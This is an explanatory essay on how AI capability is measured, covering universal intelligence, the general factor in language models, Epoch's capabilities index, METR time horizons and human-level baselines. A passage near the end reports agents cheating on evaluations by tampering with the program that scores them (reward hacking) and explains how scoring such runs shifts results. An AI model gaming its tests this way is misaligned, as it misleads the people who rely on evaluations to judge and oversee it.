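Which average is right depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness in the job at hand. An AI that can't store new memories can keep notes in a file or reread a long transcript. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and break down on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, replies that a model which writes out its reasoning step by step is also using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, yet that counts toward its AGI score. For the successor claim, the post's argument is more convincing, because an AI that can do months of research with notes in a file doesn't need to store them in its weights. But if the notes fail after a week,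 they limit the AI whatever its total score is.

The evidence for the theory of human abilities doesn't settle these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling only at a few that suit it. But it distinguishes the theory's origins from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them.

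Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile. The total is also capped at 100, so that score can't distinguish human-level AI from anything beyond it. An AI that does arithmetic a million times faster than any person gets no more than full marks.

### Counting every possible task

One way to avoid choosing abilities by hand is to include every task there could be. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in 2007. They boiled some 70 definitions of intelligence down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) quote them in *On the Measure of a Model*. Their formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

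Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks each action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ.
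- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. Simple environments therefore count most, but none counts for nothing.

Υ is a single number for any agent, human or artificial, with no ceiling at human level. Nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the shortest program for each. The difficulty of calculating Υ is partly practical, since Legg and Joel Veness showed in 2011 that one can estimate a version of it by testing agents on a sample of random short programs.

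The second and worse problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in theoretical terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine the program for environment X is 3 bits long and the program for Y is 6 bits long, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y scores 0.114 on these two environments, and an agent with the opposite strengths scores 0.027. On a machine where the program lengths are reversed, the first agent scores 0.027 and the second scores 0.114.

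Switching between two reference machines can change program lengths by only a limited number of bits, a difference theorists can often ignore. But here the length is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the effect has no useful limit. Any agent that a computer could run scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. There is also a reference machine under which AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to be optimal, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.

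They also proved that, across all computable environments, the partial order used for A and B ranks no agent above another. For any way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives. A useful scale therefore has to exclude most possible tasks, and someone has to choose which ones.

### Skill, or efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet, whose case against an intelligence explosion appeared in 2017, proposed a different quantity two years later in "On the Measure of Intelligence". As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the argument, test scores measure skill, and enough training data can buy skill without any general ability to reason. Chollet's alternative is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, over a stated range of tasks:

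intelligence = the average of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

If one program reaches a given chess rating after 500 games and another needs 5 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games to master Go, so it looks much less intelligent than its playing strength suggests.

Experience has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one system needs half as many games as another. Prior knowledge is harder to count, especially for a model that has already trained on trillions of words. Chollet's formal definition also measures information by the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute exactly. His practical substitute was ARC, a set of puzzles that give the solver only a few examples of each new rule.

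Learning efficiency matters for self-improvement because an AI that learns a lot from each experiment needs fewer of them. But an inefficient learner that already knows a great deal could still design a better successor. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency could therefore rank two AIs differently as designers than a measure of skill would, and the claim that an AI could design a more capable successor is about skill.

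### The general factor in people and in language models

The best evidence for a single scale comes from correlations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across very different tests and populations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many scores with a few hidden quantities, typically yields one general factor that accounts for 40–50% of the differences in people's results.

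Language models have a general factor too, and it is stronger. Ilić and Gignac analysed model scores from a public repository. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did the same with scores published by the company Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer used published scores for well-known models.

| Who was tested | Number of models | Number of tests | Differences explained by the first factor |
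|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | many sets of tests | 40–50% |
| Language models (Ilić and Gignac) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Language models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Language models (Krakauer) | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages come from different methods and aren't strictly comparable. They also depend on how similar the tests are. In Ilić and Gignac's data, tests of European and American history correlated at 0.97, and no test covered spatial ability, so they warn that the 66% may be too high. Still, the average correlation between their tests was 0.73, well above the 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

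Not every analysis finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study of 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The study found an average correlation of 0.56 and several related factors. Ilić and Gignac also tried to fit a structure of four abilities taken from theory about human abilities, but it did not fit. This failure is a reason to doubt that weights from human psychology, such as those Reynolds suggests, are right for AI.

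If there is a strong factor, so that strengths usually come together, pairs like A and B are rare and different averages mostly rank systems in the same order. A single score loses little information when comparing successive generations of similar models.

### Why the factor might not last

A general factor describes how scores vary together across a population, and it doesn't require a single underlying ability. In a group of children aged 4 to 14, for example, one factor will explain most of the differences in vocabulary, height and running speed because all three increase with age, even though they aren't the same ability.

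Language models have also improved over time. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each test. When he removes that trend, the first factor still explains 77% of the variation, so release date doesn't fully account for it. Model size also matters, and it can differ greatly between models released on the same day. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. In the HELM study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Developers also train models on overlapping text, which could make many skills rise together.

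Psychologists have a similar argument about people. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor appears in test scores even if the mind consists of many small, independent abilities, provided each test draws on a large share of them. If each test draws on a random half of the abilities, the expected correlation between two tests is 0.5, which is about what psychologists find. On this account, the general factor is a useful summary of the scores but doesn't cause them.

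Whichever explanation is right for today's models, the factor could weaken beyond the human range. Pre-training on human writing improves many abilities at once, but reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If progress past human level comes mainly from reinforcement learning, those abilities may improve faster than the rest. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, since it plays Go at a superhuman level and can do nothing else. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high IQs, which hints at a similar pattern in humans.

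Krakauer thinks general ability in AI has begun to split up. On a set of four tests, the first factor explains 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. However, the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and he accepts that four are too few to establish a second factor. Scores were also nearing the tests' maximum. Once every model scores above 90%, the few points still separating them are partly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. When Krakauer pools all the models, the first factor still explains about 93% of the differences, so his data don't settle whether the split has begun.

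### The case against any single scale

Dhar and colleagues want to stop measuring intelligence because, they argue, treating it as a real property inside a model adds nothing to the record of which tasks the model can do. They also point out that two systems with the same average score can have opposite weaknesses, since one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Those failures would have very different consequences for an AI that is supposed to design its successor.

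Their replacement is to plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and define generality as the inverse of the curve's spread. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder, this formula rates the first as eight times as general, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. The curve is useful, but reducing it to one number again loses the information that mattered.

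*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "general" has no meaning until someone states which tasks count, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. The results on universal intelligence support this. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. This is a serious problem for a yes-or-no label, but less so for a score. If a score is an average of task results between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can change it by at most 0.01, though that may be enough to move a system from just above the threshold for "AGI" to just below it.

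These objections rule out a number for general ability that doesn't depend on which tasks are chosen. They still allow comparisons on a stated set of tasks, such as the work of building a frontier model, and ranking one AI above another when it is at least as good at all of them. They also allow some ratios. For example, "This training method reaches the same test score with half the compute" is a statement about compute, which has a real zero, and it stays true however anyone renumbers the scores.

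## Computing one score from many tests

A single test measures only a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires combining tests of different difficulty, even though no system has taken all of them.

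Forecasters mostly use two measures to combine many test results into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each test's difficulty from AI models' test scores. METR's time horizon instead bases difficulty on how long people need for each task.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Psychologists handle this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that distinguish true ability from test difficulty (Stanford AIMS Lab, *AI Measurement Science*). The methods assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and they estimate both together from which people answered which questions correctly.

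Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, but they use average scores on whole tests because results for individual questions often aren't available. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the system's ability.
- D is the test's difficulty, which is the ability a system needs to score 50%.
- α is the test's slope. On a test with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability.

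The function σ is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. Taking the log-odds of a score, the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), reverses the function and gives α × (C − D).

Suppose two systems take two tests, with these results:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% (log-odds 1) | 12% (log-odds −2) |
| System B | 95% (log-odds 3) | 88% (log-odds 2) |

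1. Pick the easy test as the ruler by giving it a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A's ability is then 1 and B's is 3.
2. On the hard test, the log-odds rise by 4 between A and B while ability rises by 2, so the slope is 2.
3. A's log-odds on the hard test are −2, so 2 × (1 − D) = −2, and the difficulty is 2.

Suppose a new system takes only the hard test and scores 50%. Its ability must be 2, and the formula predicts 88% on the easy test. This is how the index compares systems that took different tests.

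With only two systems, the formula always fits perfectly, because two scores are just enough to determine a test's slope and difficulty. The first check comes when a third system takes both tests. If it scored 50% on the hard test but only 60% on the easy one, no single ability would explain both results. The fitting program then minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Ho and colleagues estimated about 250 numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 tests, so their formula could have fit poorly. On tests with more than 40 scores, it explained on average 81% of the variation.

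### Why zero means nothing

The choice of ruler in the example was arbitrary. If we use the hard test as the ruler instead, A's ability becomes −2 and B's becomes 2. The gap between them doubles, but every predicted score stays the same.

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, so an ability of zero means scoring 50% on that test. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 1.7 times as able. For its public index, Epoch AI instead anchored the scale to two systems, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If that is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the public one, and GPT-4 scores about 125. Zero on the public scale is far below the score of any system worth testing.

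Only the gaps between scores matter, as with Elo ratings, so Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of jumps between familiar models. For example, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A gap of 24 points is hard to picture, whereas most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in a day. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, but the procedure is much the same:

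1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times in which people completed it successfully.
3. It runs each AI on each task six times.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
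5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, this is item response theory with human time standing in for difficulty.

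On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% horizon. Since the log-odds of 80% are 1.39, β is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.41. The curve then gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

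That is a slow decline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also highlights the gap between the two horizons. If an agent ran the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, as the title's half-life suggests, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Task length alone was therefore a poor guide to which tasks it would fail.

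The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% does not mean that every attempt is a coin toss. This partly answers Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% bar has nothing to do with reliability, since GPT-5 was reliable on some of those tasks. But users still have a problem if they can't tell in advance which ones.

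### The latest readings

The table combines abilities from Ho and colleagues with horizons that METR (2026) published in January for its second set of tasks. The horizons for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| System | Released | Ability (2025 units) | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
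| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 40 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 2 h | 1.2 to 3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3.6 h | 2 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5.3 h | 2.8 to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

METR revises these figures. It first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes on the second set of tasks. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and by April the figure was about 3 hours.

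In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. On 20 November it published results from a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is a rounded press figure, so it deserves less weight than the numbers in the table.

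Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. The technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched the index, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single test explained 62%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures could overstate progress in the same way. METR scores all the tasks behind the horizon automatically, many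 of the tests in the index also have checkable answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

Progress from GPT-4 to o1 and from o1 to GPT-5 looks very different on different scales. Lee's rounded horizons for the three models are 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours.

| Rate of progress | GPT-4 to o1 (21 months) | o1 to GPT-5 (8 months) | Acceleration |
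|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes added to the horizon per month | 1.7 | 17.5 | 10 times |
| Doublings of the horizon per year | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 times |
| Units of ability per year | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.4 times |

All three rows describe the same models. Someone who says that progress became ten times faster and someone who says it became 1.4 times faster could both be reading the data correctly.

A linear rise in the ability index and an exponential rise in the time horizon can describe the same trend. Ho and colleagues convert ability, C, to a horizon in minutes with the formula e^(3.69 × C − 4.58). They estimate that the best systems were gaining 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that rate never changed, the horizon would grow 7.6-fold every year. From GPT-5's predicted 3 hours, it would reach 23 hours after one year and 175 hours after two, while ability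 would rise by the same 0.55 units each year.

None of these scales is clearly the true one. Minutes have a real zero and a real unit, but they measure the tasks, and equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to curve, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

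This changed the estimated horizons of several models from the GPT-4 period, but it affected the overall trend less than one might expect. The abilities Nguyen and Fithian estimated with their own model, once rescaled, almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian had no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again there.

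The spacing of Epoch's index depends on the assumption that test scores follow a logistic curve. Epoch describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But if someone stretched the scale above 140 and changed the curves to match, the new index would predict every score just as well. The claim that progress on the index is steady therefore depends on the choice of curve.

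### What to fix before claiming an acceleration

A claim about acceleration needs a stated starting date as well as a stated scale. In January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The tasks have to stay the same too. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models hadn't changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had changed the tasks again by November, so the 3.6-month doubling time reported then can't show that progress has slowed since January, when the figure was 89 days.

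The result also depends on which systems are included. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times faster uses the company's internal version of the index and includes unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year and Epoch's 14 cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them isn't evidence of an acceleration.

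Finally, researchers have to decide how large a change in the rate of progress counts as an acceleration. Ho and colleagues set their threshold at a doubling. They fitted two straight lines to the best systems' abilities and used a program to find the date at which the lines met, which was April 2024. Ability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the threshold.

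Ho and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data. When the speed of progress doubled, the method usually detected this within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration is as likely as not and the method never misses one, a positive result would raise the probability of acceleration only from 50% to 72%. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

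### Tests that are too easy, and too few long tasks

A test is most informative when a system scores around 50%. On a test with a slope of 1, an extra half-unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 62%, but a score of 98% only to 98.8%. On a 300-question test, the second gain is about two questions, which a few errors in the answer key could hide.

As systems saturate more of the tests in a combined score, the average keeps rising, but fewer tests separate the best systems. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from a different set of tests, in which models answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated only four. The logistic curve no longer fitted well.

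Tests can also be too hard. When almost every system scores near zero, the program can't estimate how far the systems are from succeeding. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Test designers can't avoid the problem altogether. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions can measure a narrow range of ability precisely if they are similar in difficulty, or a wide range with more noise if their difficulty varies a lot.

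A wide interval, especially above the estimate, is the warning sign for the time horizon. To find the limit of an AI's ability, METR needs tasks that the AI fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Adding long tasks helps. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

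Marcus is right that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room to measure AIs at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the range METR can measure. But the approach doesn't extend to 99% success. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task in a hundred would keep even a perfect AI from exceeding 99%.

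### Human times that nobody measured

METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks in January 2026. The other times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all 228 tasks as relying on an expert's judgement instead of valid timings.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR actually timed were a very small and biased sample. METR itself says its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because its contractors start with no more context than a new hire.

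If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the trend. The longest tasks have the fewest timings, and they determine the newest models' horizons. If the estimates are accurate for short tasks but double the true time for long ones, the latest models could appear one doubling ahead of where they are.

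### Weak links between tests

The index can compare two systems only if shared tests connect them, directly or through other systems. If system A in the example had taken only the easy test and system B only the hard one, their scores of 73% and 88% would not be enough to tell which system was better.

Epoch AI requires results from at least four tests before it gives a system a score. Coverage is still uneven, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says it is spottier for smaller models. Because the program fits all the results together, new results for one system can also shift the scores of systems whose results haven't changed.

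Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index adds hundreds of tests, most of them private, to data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's data. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with one on Epoch's.

Tests can also overlap too much. Splitting one test into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight in the index, even though the questions and answers were the same. A developer whose models happen to do well on several overlapping tests benefits from the same extra weight.

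### Training towards the test, and cheating

Developers know which tests people watch, and they can train their models on similar problems. This shows up as a score well above what the model's other results predict. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

A higher score than predicted may reflect real skill or practice for that particular test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. That could mean Anthropic cares more about coding. The difference matters for judging whether an AI could design its successor, because real strength in coding would help with that work, while practice on one test's style of question might not. New tests that the developer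 hasn't seen are the best way to tell which explanation is right.

An AI can also cheat during the test, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people review these runs before METR finalizes the scores.

How cheating runs are scored can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those runs out and 67% if any passing score counts as success. If it did equally well on every eight-hour task and its curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its 50% horizon would be about 2.5, 8 or 26 hours. None of these is simply correct, because a model that cheats may be unable to do the task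 or may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly. When cheating is common, a single horizon means very little unless it is reported with the rule used to score cheating.

### How far the score carries over to real research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer. OpenAI has published success rates for tasks from its own research work, which are messier. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

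METR's formula turns these into rough horizons, if each percentage stands for a task in the middle of its range on a log scale:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% figures lie far outside the two ranges and could easily be wrong. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and 9 minutes for Google, using OpenAI's more detailed data and correcting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons predicted from the index are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work at 80% success.

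Part of that gap comes from the definition of task length. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might finish one of METR's tasks in as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and harder tasks would hide some of the progress. Even so, a working week on METR's tasks is clearly not equivalent to a working week of research at OpenAI. The estimates also suggest that the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon, so an acceleration measured at one success rate may be absent at another.

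The gap is wider for work that no program can score. In its November evaluation, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers need evaluations to find out whether a successor has improved, so designing them is part of building a better AI.

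## Locating human level and measuring above it

Epoch's index compares AI systems only with each other, so it doesn't show where human level is. Adding that mark requires putting people on the same scale, and the mark's position depends on which people are chosen.

### The same score against different people

GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists average about 70% on it and that leading models had already reached 85–88%.

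Suppose a test draws a third of its questions from each of physics, chemistry and biology. A weaker model scores 60% in all three, and a specialist scores 70% in their own field and 35% in the other two.

| Who takes the test | Their score | An AI that scores 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult, guessing among four options | 25% | far above human level |
| One specialist, answering everything | 47% | above human level |
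| One specialist, answering only questions in their own field | 70% | below human level |
| A team with the best specialist in each field (invented figure) | 90% | far below human level |

Someone could report this result as "AI beats scientists" or "AI falls short of scientists" and get every number right. Even the models at 85–88% have beaten only the average specialist, and a superhuman AI has to beat the specialists who score well above 70%.

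The companies' definitions don't specify which humans AI should be compared with. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google refers to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out that "humans" here could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average of everybody. Researchers are usually more specific. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median human. They expect that the first AI to reach that level on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

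To judge whether an AI could design its successor, we should compare the AI with the people who build frontier models now, first individually and then as a whole staff.

### Rating questions by how few people can answer them

A human average for one test is useless once a harder test replaces it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by rating the questions themselves. Their method, called ADeLe, works as follows:

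1. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5+", with three example questions per level.
2. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of 900 ratings, it agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
3. They gave the questions to 15 AI models. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level.
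4. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

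Rating tests by how much of each ability they demand resolves some of the contradictory claims about what AI can do. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand very different amounts of reasoning. It also reports that the ratings predict with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on an unfamiliar task.

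The levels are also meant to reflect human ability. For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues based them on stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. Education statistics suggested that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l, so an ability of 4.3 means a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that about one person in 2,000 can answer. They then applied the same rule of thumb to the other abilities.

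Romero and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original scales, checked the rule against results from five sets of human tests. The test-takers were not typical of humanity. One set of results came from 15-year-old pupils, another from British adults aged 40 to 69, and a third from 189 residents of Britain and the United States. The researchers therefore asked language models to convert each result to a figure for the whole world. In one prompt, they described a question about walking speed that 19% of the pupils answered correctly, and asked what share of all people alive in 2025 would get it right, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health and for how much people forget.

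If the rule of thumb were correct, each step up a level would divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The estimates were very different:

| Demand | Each level divides the share who succeed by | Three levels divide it by about |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much there is to read and do) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
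| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

An AI that climbs three levels in knowledge has therefore passed far more people than one that climbs three levels in spatial reasoning. Romero and colleagues conclude that, after this correction, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

I wouldn't rely on the individual numbers, given how the conversion performed when Romero and colleagues could check it.

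In that check, the language models were given one group's score (such as that of men, or pupils from one country) and had to estimate the score for everyone who took the test. On short reasoning puzzles, their estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for assuming that everyone scored the same as the group. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the same assumption. The models' estimates followed the real order of difficulty reasonably well in a cluster of countries that included the United States and England, but hardly at all in one that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

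Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so the final conversion can't be checked in the same way. It also varied between models. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' scores by 9 points on average and the other four models' by 43 to 45 points, so at most one of these two sizes of adjustment can be about right.

"The whole world" is also an easier standard than it sounds. As Romero and colleagues point out, it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI can match its average before it matches the average of healthy, educated adults.

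### Where percentiles stop

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, ranks AI by its percentile among skilled adults. A "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who can do the task, so for English writing it covers adults who are literate and fluent in English.

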